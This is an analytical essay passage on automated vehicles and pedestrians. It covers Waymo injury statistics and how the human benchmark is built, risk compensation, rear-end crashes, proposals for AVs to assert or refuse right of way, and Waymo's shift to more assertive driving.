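Someone who learns how an AV behaves may have to relearn it after a software update. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Marc Schreiber describes crossing in front of a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. He had relied on the car to wait, as Waymos had done before. He guessed that the company had made its cars more aggressive, and Waymo confirmed that it had been trying to make them more assertive.

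Updates are frequent. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the June 2026 recall came little more than a month after another, which covered 3,791 cars that could drive into flooded roads. Updates also don't always work as intended. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were still passing school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, after a software update in November and a recall in December. The school district had counted 24 violations in all. Parents who had read about the fix could reasonably have expected the cars to stop.

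The researchers who reported the shuttles' hard stops in Oslo filmed the same junction a year later and found that the shuttles yielded to cyclists more often. In several cases, the cyclist and the shuttle stopped for each other. De Ceunynck and colleagues suggest that cyclists may have learned in 2019 not to trust the shuttles. If so, an improvement in the software made the cyclists' experience out of date.

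Frequent updates can keep a commuter from ever learning to rely on a shuttle. By the earlier rule, a commuter has to see a slow shuttle stop 100 times without a failure before it is worthwhile to walk in front of it. Suppose the commuter sees 40 stops a month, and each monthly update makes half of all past experience useless. The useful experience just before an update then never exceeds 40 + 20 + 10 + …, or 80 stops, so the commuter never becomes confident enough. Updates that don't change how the shuttle yields would slow learning much less, but pedestrians can't tell which ones those are.

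AVs from different companies also behave differently, as Waymo's and Lyft's do at stop signs. Someone who has learned to expect one company's cars to hang back could badly misjudge another's.

### Should automated vehicles carry a mark?

With a visible mark on AVs, people would know which expectations to apply. Suppose one car in ten is an AV that yields 75% of the time, and the rest have human drivers who yield 16% of the time. Pedestrians who can't tell them apart do best by guessing that every car will keep going, and are right in 78% of encounters. If AVs are marked, pedestrians can guess that those cars will stop, and are right in 83%. For the AVs alone, the share of correct guesses rises from 25% to 75%. But if the AVs yield only half the time, as the shuttles did at Oslo's cruise terminal, the mark doesn't improve the guesses.

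A driver following an AV could also see the mark and leave more room for sudden stops. For a pedestrian who knows only one company's cars, the company's name would be more useful than a general "automated" mark.

The same mark makes AVs easier to exploit, because people no longer mistake them for cars with human drivers. Drivers in the Dutch field test said they would accept shorter gaps in front of a car marked this way, although the "self-driving" label made people in British Columbia slightly less comfortable.

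The choice is largely theoretical for today's robotaxis because people can already recognize them by their sensors. That will change if manufacturers build the sensors into the bodywork.

A light that comes on only when the car is already braking to yield may be better than a marking that identifies the car as automated. Pedestrians would learn what they need to cross in front of that car, but someone looking for an AV to exploit could not use the light to tell which cars further up the road are certain to stop. Regular users of a crossing might still discover that stepping towards the kerb turns the light on. The design would also have to make clear, as the "Walk" sign did not, that the light applies to only one car in one lane.

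## Does predictable yielding reduce injuries?

The largest set of injury data on automated vehicles comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places, and in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

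The table breaks down the injury crashes by type. The human figures are the numbers that Waymo would expect from average drivers.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
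| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| All injury crashes, including other types | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |

The estimated reductions are based on only seven pedestrian crashes and nine cyclist crashes, so chance could have affected them. Even if the figures for human drivers are exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 84% to 97% for pedestrians and from about 74% to 94% for cyclists.

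### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, they count each reported one as about 1.47. They also give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, which tend to be dense districts where human drivers crash more often.

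The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits a human-driven car has the same crash rate as each of those cars, but comparing its rate with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

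The adjustments make a large difference. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The choice of area probably matters even more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports a rate of 1.27, based on unadjusted police records for the whole urban area, including suburbs.

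A study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides a useful independent check. They read every crash report that operators of highly automated vehicles had to file with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

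Only one of the 64 involved a pedestrian, and three involved cyclists. The cyclist rate was 19% higher than the rate for human drivers, but with only three crashes, the true figure could be from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Operators also have to report even trivial contact with a cyclist, which human drivers seldom report.

A harsher test compares Waymo's newer figures with the human rates from Teoh and colleagues. It is unfair to Waymo because the robotaxis drive in city centres, while the human drivers were in suburbs where few people walk or cycle. At the human rates, drivers would have hit about 23 pedestrians and 14 cyclists in 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians and nine with cyclists. The pedestrian figure was about 70% lower, too large a difference to attribute to chance. The cyclist figure was about a third lower,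 which could easily be chance. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians is therefore strong, but the size of the benefit to cyclists depends heavily on the benchmark.

### How much of the gain comes from yielding?

The comparison combines the effects of every difference between a robotaxi and an average driver. A robotaxi monitors all directions, reacts quickly, keeps to the speed limit and is never impaired by alcohol. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". A robotaxi's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller, but nobody knows how many miles those people drive, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate.

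Single-vehicle crashes give some idea of how much these other advantages can reduce injuries. Yielding can't prevent a car from hitting a lamp post, yet Waymo's cars had 97% fewer injury crashes of this kind, compared with 93% fewer with pedestrians. The fall in pedestrian crashes therefore doesn't prove that yielding helped. Some of it must come from braking for people in the road, but an AV could do that without yielding to pedestrians on the pavement.

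Left turns across oncoming traffic are a better place to look for an effect of yielding, because the turning driver has to wait for a gap. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of driverless vehicles from all American operators with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for AVs as for human drivers. This is consistent with AVs waiting for longer gaps, but the figure includes cases in which the other driver turned across the AV's path. It also depends on an AI model's classification of the operators' own reports, and Jang had no separate record to check this category against.

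Waymo has released videos that show how quick braking helps people who probably weren't relying on it. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) describes one in which a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car and the robotaxi stops in time. In another, the robotaxi avoids a cyclist crossing against a red light at night. Waymo chose the clips, so they don't indicate how often its cars avoid such collisions.

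Empty vehicles complicate the comparison too. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between AVs and human-driven vehicles in how often a serious crash injures someone. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deploys also fell by 82%, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Empty cars can't explain the pedestrian figure, since the person most at risk is outside the car.

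The record can't isolate the effect of yielding, but it does limit how much harm people can be doing by exploiting it. It includes injuries to pedestrians who step out expecting a Waymo to stop and are hit, and injuries caused by drivers who cut in too close. Any extra risks people now take around Waymo's cars haven't come close to cancelling the safety gain. But this applies only while most people still meet few robotaxis, and only to crashes in which something touches the Waymo. If none of the three vehicles that collided behind a stopped Waymo in Denver touched it, Waymo's comparison leaves that crash out.

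### Spending safety on faster crossings

People may respond to a safer vehicle by taking more risks, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths. He argued that better-protected drivers drove less carefully, and that more pedestrian deaths offset any lives saved inside the cars. If a crash becomes less harmful, it makes sense for drivers to accept a little more danger to arrive sooner.

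In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. If that were right, safer vehicles could not reduce injuries for long unless people also wanted to take less risk. Wilde later cited a Munich study in which taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because the drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners faster and braked harder.

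Other researchers dispute both claims. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that American seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers became more careless. Full compensation is also unlikely to be a general rule, because people can't adjust to a safety feature they don't notice and have no reason to adjust if taking more risk gains them nothing. Pedestrians facing an AV are more likely to compensate than drivers wearing seat belts, because they can see the vehicle stop and walking in front of it saves them time immediately.

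Whether they end up safer depends on how much of the gain they spend. Call a crossing risky if the vehicle has to brake to avoid a collision. Suppose that pedestrians on a certain street make 1,000 risky crossings a year in front of human drivers, who fail to stop once in 1,000 times. That makes one collision a year. AVs that fail only once in 100,000 times then replace the human drivers, and pedestrians, noticing this, make ten times as many risky crossings:

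10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1

There is now one collision every ten years, a tenth of the original rate, because the failure rate fell by a factor of 100 while pedestrians made ten times as many risky crossings to save time. In general, if the failure rate falls by a factor of *r* and risky crossings rise by a factor of *k*, collisions change by a factor of *k*/*r*, so they fall as long as *k* is smaller than *r*. On this street, pedestrians would have to make 100,000 risky crossings a year for collisions to return to their original rate.

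Risky crossings may not be able to increase 100-fold. In Minnesota, only 4% of pedestrians set off before there was a sufficient gap. If all pedestrians did so, risky crossings would rise 25-fold, unless people also began to cross in places or at times they now avoid.

Waymo's record gives an estimate of *r*/*k*, but not of *r* or *k* separately. Its cars had seven pedestrian crashes instead of 93, a 13-fold reduction that already includes the effect of any extra risks pedestrians take. If everything else stayed the same, pedestrians would have to make 13 times as many risky crossings in front of Waymo's cars as they do now to bring injuries back to the level for human drivers.

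The example treats the AV's failure rate as fixed, but the rate would rise if people began to step out within the AV's stopping distance. Suppose some of the 10,000 pedestrians step out so close that the AV always hits them. The other collisions amount to 0.1 a year, so another 0.9 would cancel the gain, and that would happen if slightly fewer than one pedestrian in 11,000 stepped out that close.

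Injuries are also an incomplete measure of what pedestrians gain. Someone who never stepped out in front of human drivers but now does so in front of AVs has taken on a new risk. By the crossing rule, that risk may still be worth taking, as it was for the pedestrian who saved 10 seconds in exchange for an expected loss of one second. A city could therefore record a few more injuries on some streets even though the people who walk there are better off by their own standards.

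### Collisions from behind

If an AV brakes for a pedestrian and the driver behind doesn't, the pedestrian escapes but somebody else may get hurt. Teoh and colleagues classify a crash as involving a pedestrian only if a vehicle touched one, so they would count this as an ordinary rear-end collision. Yielding could therefore improve the pedestrian figures and worsen the rear-end figures, and the statistics might not show that the two changes are connected.

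AVs seldom run into the car ahead. Among rear-end crashes that caused a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang found that driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. For human-driven vehicles the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has a vehicle in front and one behind. The result was similar for operators other than Waymo, but they had too few crashes for it to mean much.

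A lopsided ratio can arise because AVs rarely hit other vehicles or because other vehicles often hit them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires crash rates per mile. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and the true value could range from 65% less often to 3% more often. These rates suggest that the lopsided ratio comes mainly from good driving by the AVs, and they provide no evidence that braking for pedestrians has made rear-end crashes more common.

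Jang looked for an effect of abrupt braking by checking how the AVs were moving. Of the AVs hit from behind, 52% were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven vehicles. Jang takes this as a sign that the AVs' driving style isn't contributing to these crashes. But the figure doesn't settle the question, because a car that has just braked hard is often still moving when the vehicle behind hits it, so abrupt braking might produce a smaller share of stationary cars.

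Waymo's larger and newer dataset is less reassuring than the IIHS study. It has 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. The human driver would be in the front car in about half of those 169, or 85. If Jang's ratio of one to eight applies to Waymo's 88, another vehicle ran into the Waymo in about 78. By this rough estimate, drivers run into the back of a Waymo and injure someone nearly as often as they do with any other car. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human figure would be about 57, which is lower than Waymo's 78.

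Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers', in large part because the other types have become so rare. Careful driving helps a car avoid hitting things, but it does little to stop a distracted driver from hitting the car from behind.

Understanding AI counted 78 serious crashes involving Waymos from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or red light in half of those 48, moving in 13, and stopped for a passenger in four. Only six of the 48 happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The pattern was similar in the previous six months, when 24 of 45 serious crashes happened while the Waymo wasn't moving, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*.

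If the share found here, six in 48, applied to all 88 front-to-rear injury crashes in Waymo's record, about 11 would have happened while the car was yielding. That estimate could be too high as a count of crashes caused by Waymo's yielding, because some would also have happened to a human driver who yielded. It could be too low because some of the 13 collisions with a moving Waymo may also have followed sudden braking. By comparison, Waymo calculates that its cars avoided 143 injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Even if yielding accounts for only a tenth of those, it prevented about as many injury crashes as it caused. The crashes it caused were probably less severe, because seat belts and a steel body protect people in cars.

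### Boldness in front of human drivers

If pedestrians learn to step out in front of AVs and then do the same in front of human drivers, AV crash figures won't include the resulting injuries, because no AV is involved in those crashes. The injuries would raise the crash rate for human drivers, so an AV fleet whose own rate hadn't changed could look safer by comparison.

No study appears to have measured whether boldness around AVs carries over to a pedestrian's next encounter with an ordinary car, but the worry is reasonable. Pedestrians have a strong motive to distinguish the two kinds of vehicle, and with today's robotaxis they usually can. However, people cross familiar streets largely out of habit and may not check what is coming each time.

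A small carry-over would be enough to matter. Take the street with 1,000 risky crossings a year again, and suppose that AVs replace only some of the human-driven vehicles. Pedestrians make ten times as many risky crossings in front of each AV, which is 100 times less likely to hit them. If *a* is the share of AVs, collisions return to their old level when risky crossings in front of each remaining human driver rise by a factor of

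(1 − 0.1*a*)/(1 − *a*)

| Share of AVs | Rise in risky crossings in front of human drivers that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 810% |

The early years are the most delicate, because rare AVs prevent few injuries and almost every vehicle that a newly confident pedestrian meets has a human driver. However, people who seldom meet an AV have little opportunity to become confident. As AVs become common, pedestrians learn more from them, but they are also less likely to make a mistake in front of a human driver because fewer human drivers remain.

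Researchers could look for the effect by comparing pedestrian injuries from human-driven vehicles in districts with many robotaxis and in similar districts with few. They would probably miss it while AVs are a small share of traffic. In a city where human drivers injure 1,000 pedestrians a year, chance alone can move the total by about 6% in either direction. With AVs at 1% of traffic, a 0.9% rise in these injuries would cancel out the AVs' entire safety benefit but be too small to detect.

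## Should an automated vehicle sometimes refuse to yield?

If people step or drive in front of AVs because they know the vehicles will stop, one remedy is to build AVs that sometimes don't. In *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that bored people would pretend to step off the kerb just to make a driverless car stop. They don't do this to human drivers, who might retaliate, but nobody would let an AV retaliate. Brooks expected AVs to end up as "very wimpy drivers" that slow everybody down and make them angry.

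Charles Fox, who helped to develop Sequential Chicken, goes further. In a consultation response published in 2019 by the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, he argued that an AV must pose a "credible threat" to hit people, or to harm them in some lesser way, "in order to make any progress at all". As with nuclear weapons, the vehicle would hardly ever carry out the threat, but its software would have to give it some small probability of doing so. Wayve, an AV developer, also thought that AVs would probably need to edge through pedestrians in most city centres.

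On a quiet street, refusing to yield would gain very little. In the payoff table for the crossing, the pair loses 4 seconds whoever waits, so an AV that wins priority only moves the delay to the pedestrian. The gain is much larger at a busy crossing. If an average of one pedestrian steps out every second, an AV that needs a 5-second gap waits 142 seconds on average. If people paused for 5 seconds to let it through, about five of them would wait an average of 2.5 seconds each, or 12.5 seconds in total, which would cut total delay by about 90%. A traffic light could create the same pause without threatening anyone, but not every busy crossing has one.

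### A small chance of not yielding

Camara and Fox first consider an AV that plays the equilibrium of Sequential Chicken, in which some pedestrians give way because the vehicle might not.

The crossing rule shows how often a vehicle must refuse to yield to deter a pedestrian. In the earlier example, the pedestrian stepped out only if the chance of the vehicle not yielding was below about 1 in 100,000, and the AV accidentally failed to yield once in a million times. To deter this pedestrian, its maker would have to add deliberate refusals until the total passed 1 in 100,000. The car would then be ten times as dangerous as it needed to be to anyone who stepped out anyway, though still 100 times less dangerous than the human driver in the example.

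If automated vehicles refused to yield only rarely, pedestrians couldn't learn this by watching them. The company would have to announce that its cars occasionally run people over on purpose, or wait for the public to read about a case, and it is hard to imagine a company doing either.

### Discomfort instead of a collision

Camara and Fox call deliberate crashes undesirable and unethical. But in their model, frequent mild penalties from the vehicle can deter people as well as rare severe ones. They mention sounding the horn, spraying water and showing offenders on video billboards. They chose to study a personal-space penalty, which is the discomfort a person feels when a vehicle comes very close without touching them.

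The idea comes from proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. The anthropologist Edward Hall described four zones in 1966: intimate (up to 0.45 metres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public (anything further). Camara and Fox derive their own zones from who could still prevent a collision at each distance.

Closest to the pedestrian is the crash zone, where the vehicle can no longer stop. A vehicle with speed *v* and reaction time *t* needs a distance of

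*vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*)

where *μ* measures the tyres' grip on the road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Furthest away is the escape zone, where the pedestrian can get clear without any help. Someone walking at speed *u* takes *w*/*u* seconds to cross in front of a vehicle of width *w*, and the vehicle covers *vw*/*u* in that time. The escape zone begins at that distance, or further out if the pedestrian needs time to react. Between the two lies the trust zone, where the vehicle can still stop but the pedestrian can't get out of its way. Only the vehicle can prevent a collision there.

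The table assumes that the AV is 1.8 metres wide, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It also assumes that the pedestrian is already walking at 1.4 metres per second.

| Vehicle's speed | Crash zone | Trust zone | Escape zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | under 0.8 m | 0.8–1.8 m | over 1.8 m |
| 15 km/h | under 3.3 m | 3.3–5.4 m | over 5.4 m |
| 30 km/h | under 9.1 m | 9.1–10.7 m | over 10.7 m |

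An AV could make a pushy pedestrian uncomfortable by entering the trust zone and then stopping before the crash zone. This might be practical for a shuttle or a delivery robot, but a car at 30 km/h crosses the trust zone in about a fifth of a second. At about 40 km/h the zone disappears, because a car too close for the pedestrian to get out of the way is also too close to stop. A car at normal city speeds therefore can't frighten someone this way without endangering them.

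Camara and Fox report that when the vehicle moves at the pedestrian's speed, their formulas reproduce Hall's social zone to within 4%. They suggest this explains why people keep the distances they do. The match depends on the reaction times and widths they chose, since in the table the zone runs from 0.8 to 1.8 metres at roughly walking pace, about half as far out as Hall's.

It is also unclear whether discomfort would deter many people. Pedestrians who can still cross first will put up with a close pass if the time saved matters more to them than the discomfort. Soni and Fox estimated that pedestrians considered a crash with their slow vehicle as bad as a 3-second delay. Even if discomfort accounted for all 3 seconds, it wouldn't deter someone who saves 4 seconds by going first, let alone the 9.43 seconds that pedestrians waited on average in Minnesota. A close pass by a full-sized car may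 be much more unpleasant, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Creeping forward

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Brooks suggested a gentler approach, in which the car could inch forward and stop if the pedestrian started towards the road. At 2 km/h, an AV that reacts in half a second stops within about 30 centimetres, so it can edge onto the crossing with little risk to anyone it has detected. Once its bonnet is over the crossing, people have to walk round it or wait.

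Creeping works best on a moving crowd, where each person has to decide whether to step in front of the car. Someone who stands still in front of it can force it to stop. In responses published by the Scottish Law Commission, the Freight Transport Association similarly thought edging through was acceptable if the pedestrians were moving and could get past the vehicle, but not if they were stationary. Another respondent, Apollo Vehicle Safety, accepted edging forward to encourage people to give way but thought deliberate contact was unlikely ever to be acceptable.

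An AV that creeps forward but stops at a pedestrian's every slight movement would cause the same problem as at American four-way stops, where AVs seem to start taking their turn and then give it up. Slow, steady movement is easier to understand. A spoken warning might also help, and the engineering firm Amey proposed one like the alarm on a reversing lorry.

### Planning for how people respond

Instead of using a threat, the AV's software can predict how people will react to its movements and choose accordingly. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making*, describe a planner of this kind. Let *m* be the number of seconds by which the pedestrian would reach the conflict point ahead of the car. The planner expects someone whose normal walking speed is *u* to walk at

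*u*/(1 + *e*^(*c* − *m*))

where *c* is larger for more cautious people. If *c* is 2 and the pedestrian would arrive 4 seconds ahead, the planner expects them to walk at 88% of their normal speed. If they would arrive only 1 second ahead, it expects 27%. By braking, the car increases *m* and the predicted pedestrian speeds up. By carrying on, it reduces *m* and the predicted pedestrian hangs back. The software compares possible accelerations in this way and picks the one with the best balance of comfort, speed and distance from the pedestrian.

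Varga and colleagues had 25 people walk in front of a simulated car and compared this planner with two others. One used simpler rules to account for the pedestrian's intentions, and the other ignored those intentions and drove conservatively. Both planners that considered intentions generally got through the encounters faster than the conservative one, but they left smaller safety margins. Participants tended to prefer them. The new planner did about as well as the simpler rules on most measures, so the experiment is stronger evidence for considering pedestrians' intentions than for this particular way of predicting their responses.

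Such a planner can also be pushy even if nobody programmed it to threaten pedestrians. If it predicts that people hang back when the car keeps coming, then continuing may score best among its possible plans. The formula depends only on timing, so with the same *c* the planner would predict that a blind pedestrian will slow down for a car they can't see. How much space it leaves then depends on how heavily its designers weighted safety.

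### The reputation of a fleet

A human driver who refuses to yield to a pedestrian gains a few seconds and will probably never meet that person again. A fleet of AVs running the same program is more like one player who meets thousands of people a day, and what one person sees can influence what the next one does. In a 1989 model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once but know what happened before. If the opponents think there is even a small chance that the player is committed to a certain action, a sufficiently patient player can do almost as well as if it were committed, by repeating that action until the opponents expect it.

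Suppose that a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds, so that pedestrians step out only if they think the chance of the vehicle going is below 1/49. At first, they think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fleet never yields. The first pedestrian puts the chance of the AV going below 1/49, steps out, and is hit. By Bayes' rule, the next pedestrian should put the chance that the fleet never yields at 49 in 1,000 or more. That is above 1/49, so they wait, and so does everyone after them. The fleet loses 100 seconds in the crash but saves 4 seconds in every later encounter, so it recovers the loss after 25 encounters.

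If a crash counts as a loss of a million seconds, the original 1 in 1,000 suspicion that the fleet never yields is enough to keep every pedestrian on the kerb, even if the fleet never hits anyone. But the fleet loses this advantage as soon as one of its cars stops for somebody, because a vehicle that never yields would not have stopped. People learn about every car with the same software from that one stop, whereas they learn little about the next driver when a human stops.

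The model describes what a company could gain but doesn't address what it should do. It counts the crash as the fleet's loss, although most of the harm falls on the pedestrian, and it assumes that everyone knows what happened to the people before them. A reputation for refusing occasionally would be harder to build than one for never yielding, because people can't tell from an ordinary stop whether a car always yields or sometimes refuses.

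### When people step out by mistake

Even if everyone knows that a vehicle will go, some people will step in front of it because they are looking the other way, misjudge its speed or trip. Let *e* be the chance that this happens in an encounter, and *C* the crash cost. A vehicle that refuses to stop saves the 4 seconds it would have lost by yielding, but causes an average loss of *eC* seconds. Refusing pays only if

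*e* < 4/*C*

If a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds, refusing to stop saves time overall only if mistakes occur in fewer than 4% of encounters, which seems easy to achieve. If a crash counts as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds, the limit is 4 in a million. In Minnesota, about one encounter in 207 was a close call. If only one in a thousand of those close calls began with a pedestrian's mistake, the mistake rate *e* would be nearly 5 in a million, which is above the second limit, and refusing to stop would lose more time than it saved.

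This argument rules out a vehicle that never stops, but it is much weaker against one that refuses to yield at random once in 100,000 times. Even if every close call in Minnesota had been a pedestrian's mistake, the average loss from such rare refusals would be only about 0.05 seconds per encounter. On a quiet street, the threat of refusal is still not worthwhile, because the pedestrian loses the 4 seconds that the vehicle saves. At the busy crossing, where making way for one AV would save 130 seconds overall, the time saved would outweigh the loss, so rejecting the threat there requires a moral or legal objection.

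### Objections to threatening people

The two law commissions asked whether AVs should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who didn't move would face some chance of injury. Of the 125 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 were strongly against and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions, according to the Scottish Law Commission. One respondent called it a "crazy question". The respondents included AV companies, law firms, charities and private individuals, so the numbers don't measure public opinion, but the responses contain most of the arguments for and against.

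Many people see a deliberate risk as worse than a driver's lapse, even if the chance of injury is smaller. Defenders of programmed refusals can reply that a careless driver hurts people just as badly, and that a car which refuses to yield once in 100,000 times would still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But the company could have sold the same car without the refusals, which would have been safer still. The car also refuses at random, regardless of why someone is in the road, so it could refuse to yield to a father running after a toddler as easily as to a commuter pushing in. Camara and Fox acknowledge that the law might treat a death that programmers had planned for as murder rather than manslaughter.

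Some people can't respond to a threat because they can't perceive it or can't move quickly. The charity DeafblindUK said that edging through would be acceptable only if the sensors could stop the vehicle before it touched anyone who is deaf, blind or unable to get out of the way. Small children are in the same position. An AV could try to recognise a white cane or a wheelchair and always yield to its user, but it can't see that someone is deaf. Predicting behaviour from people's appearance raises other problems. Fox told the commissions that older people may be more assertive because they expect drivers to give way, and that behaviour might even correlate statistically with skin colour. Fox thought using these predictions raised big ethical questions, and Camara and Fox warn that it could conflict with equality law.

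Frightening people is a harm even if nobody is injured. Someone frail may fall when a car lunges towards them, and others may avoid walking where they expect it to happen. Camara and Fox say there is almost no precedent for engineers deliberately harming members of the public, but speed humps deliberately make drivers uncomfortable and few people object. A speed hump stays in one place, though, and a driver can avoid the jolt by slowing down, whereas a pedestrian can't always tell what will make a car come closer.

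Some respondents objected in principle to making people give way to vehicles. John Parkin, a transport professor, argued that edging through would give vehicles rights equal to or greater than those of people. His argument is persuasive when the AV is empty or carrying a parcel, but less so when it is carrying passengers, who are also people. A bus may hold more passengers than there are pedestrians at the crossing.

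### Keeping a turn without making a threat

An AV can keep its legal priority over someone waiting at the kerb and still brake for anyone who steps into the road. This is much less troubling than refusing to brake for someone already in the road, which puts them at risk whether or not they should be there. The person at the kerb loses a few seconds but faces no new danger, provided that the AV slows down enough to stop if they step out.

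A determined pedestrian can still take advantage of this AV by stepping out, but in Minnesota only 4% of pedestrians set off before there was a sufficient gap. If pedestrians treated the AV in the same way, it would lose 4 seconds in 4% of encounters, an average of 0.16 seconds per encounter, compared with 4 seconds if it stopped for everyone. It would save nearly as much time as an AV that threatened pedestrians. This depends on pedestrians' habits, which may change as they learn that the AV always brakes for them. If their habits do change, the company could consider having its cars creep forward at busy crossings or take other routes before it considers frightening pedestrians.

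Refusing to yield counts as keeping priority only if the AV had priority to begin with. Geoffrey Fowler had legal priority when stepping onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, but Waymos drove past without yielding. According to an extract in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, they did so even when Fowler was stuck on a small median halfway across the road.

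### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo has changed its cars' driving so that they keep their own priority and sometimes encroach on other people's. The journalist Katherine Bindley told NPR in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that a Waymo used to always let a human driver go first if they arrived at a four-way stop together. By late 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco that arrived first was more likely to take its turn than before. Drivers who had counted on going first lost an advantage they had no legal right to.

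The cars had also begun to roll forward at crosswalks before pedestrians had finished crossing, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). Many human drivers do this, although it is technically illegal. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, said that being assertive makes a driver "more predictable" because other people expect it. That is true if they expect the car to drive like a person. Someone used to Waymos always waiting, as Marc Schreiber was before one accelerated just behind him, would find the new behaviour harder to predict at first.

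The company's reason for the change was similar to Brooks's worry. Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product director, said the company had to make its cars "confidently assertive" to expand in San Francisco, because passive cars disrupt busy traffic (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). The cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Waymo denies that it intends the cars to break traffic laws, but police in San Bruno, California, stopped one for an illegal U-turn in September 2025.

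Residents disagree about the result. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger in San Francisco, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck. She now finds them at least as agile as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars uncomfortably closely. Another resident, Cossette Drossler, told Bindley that she doesn't want to wait behind a Waymo at an empty junction, but doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when it's safe to bend the rules. Passengers get a faster journey, but people outside the car bear much of any added risk.

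Some experts suspect that assertive driving has contributed to more serious failures. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, and the company refused the school district's request to stay away from schools while children were getting on and off, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suggested that Waymo may be relying more on software that learns directly from human driving and so picks up human faults. Wendy Ju of Cornell Tech pointed out that every driver has trouble around school buses.

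The evidence linking these violations to more assertive driving is circumstantial. Austin had recently fitted its buses with cameras, so it could count violations that other cities would miss, and nobody has published a comparison of Waymo's cars before and after they became more assertive. But a car clearly has no right of way at a stopped school bus. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo passed a bus while students were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

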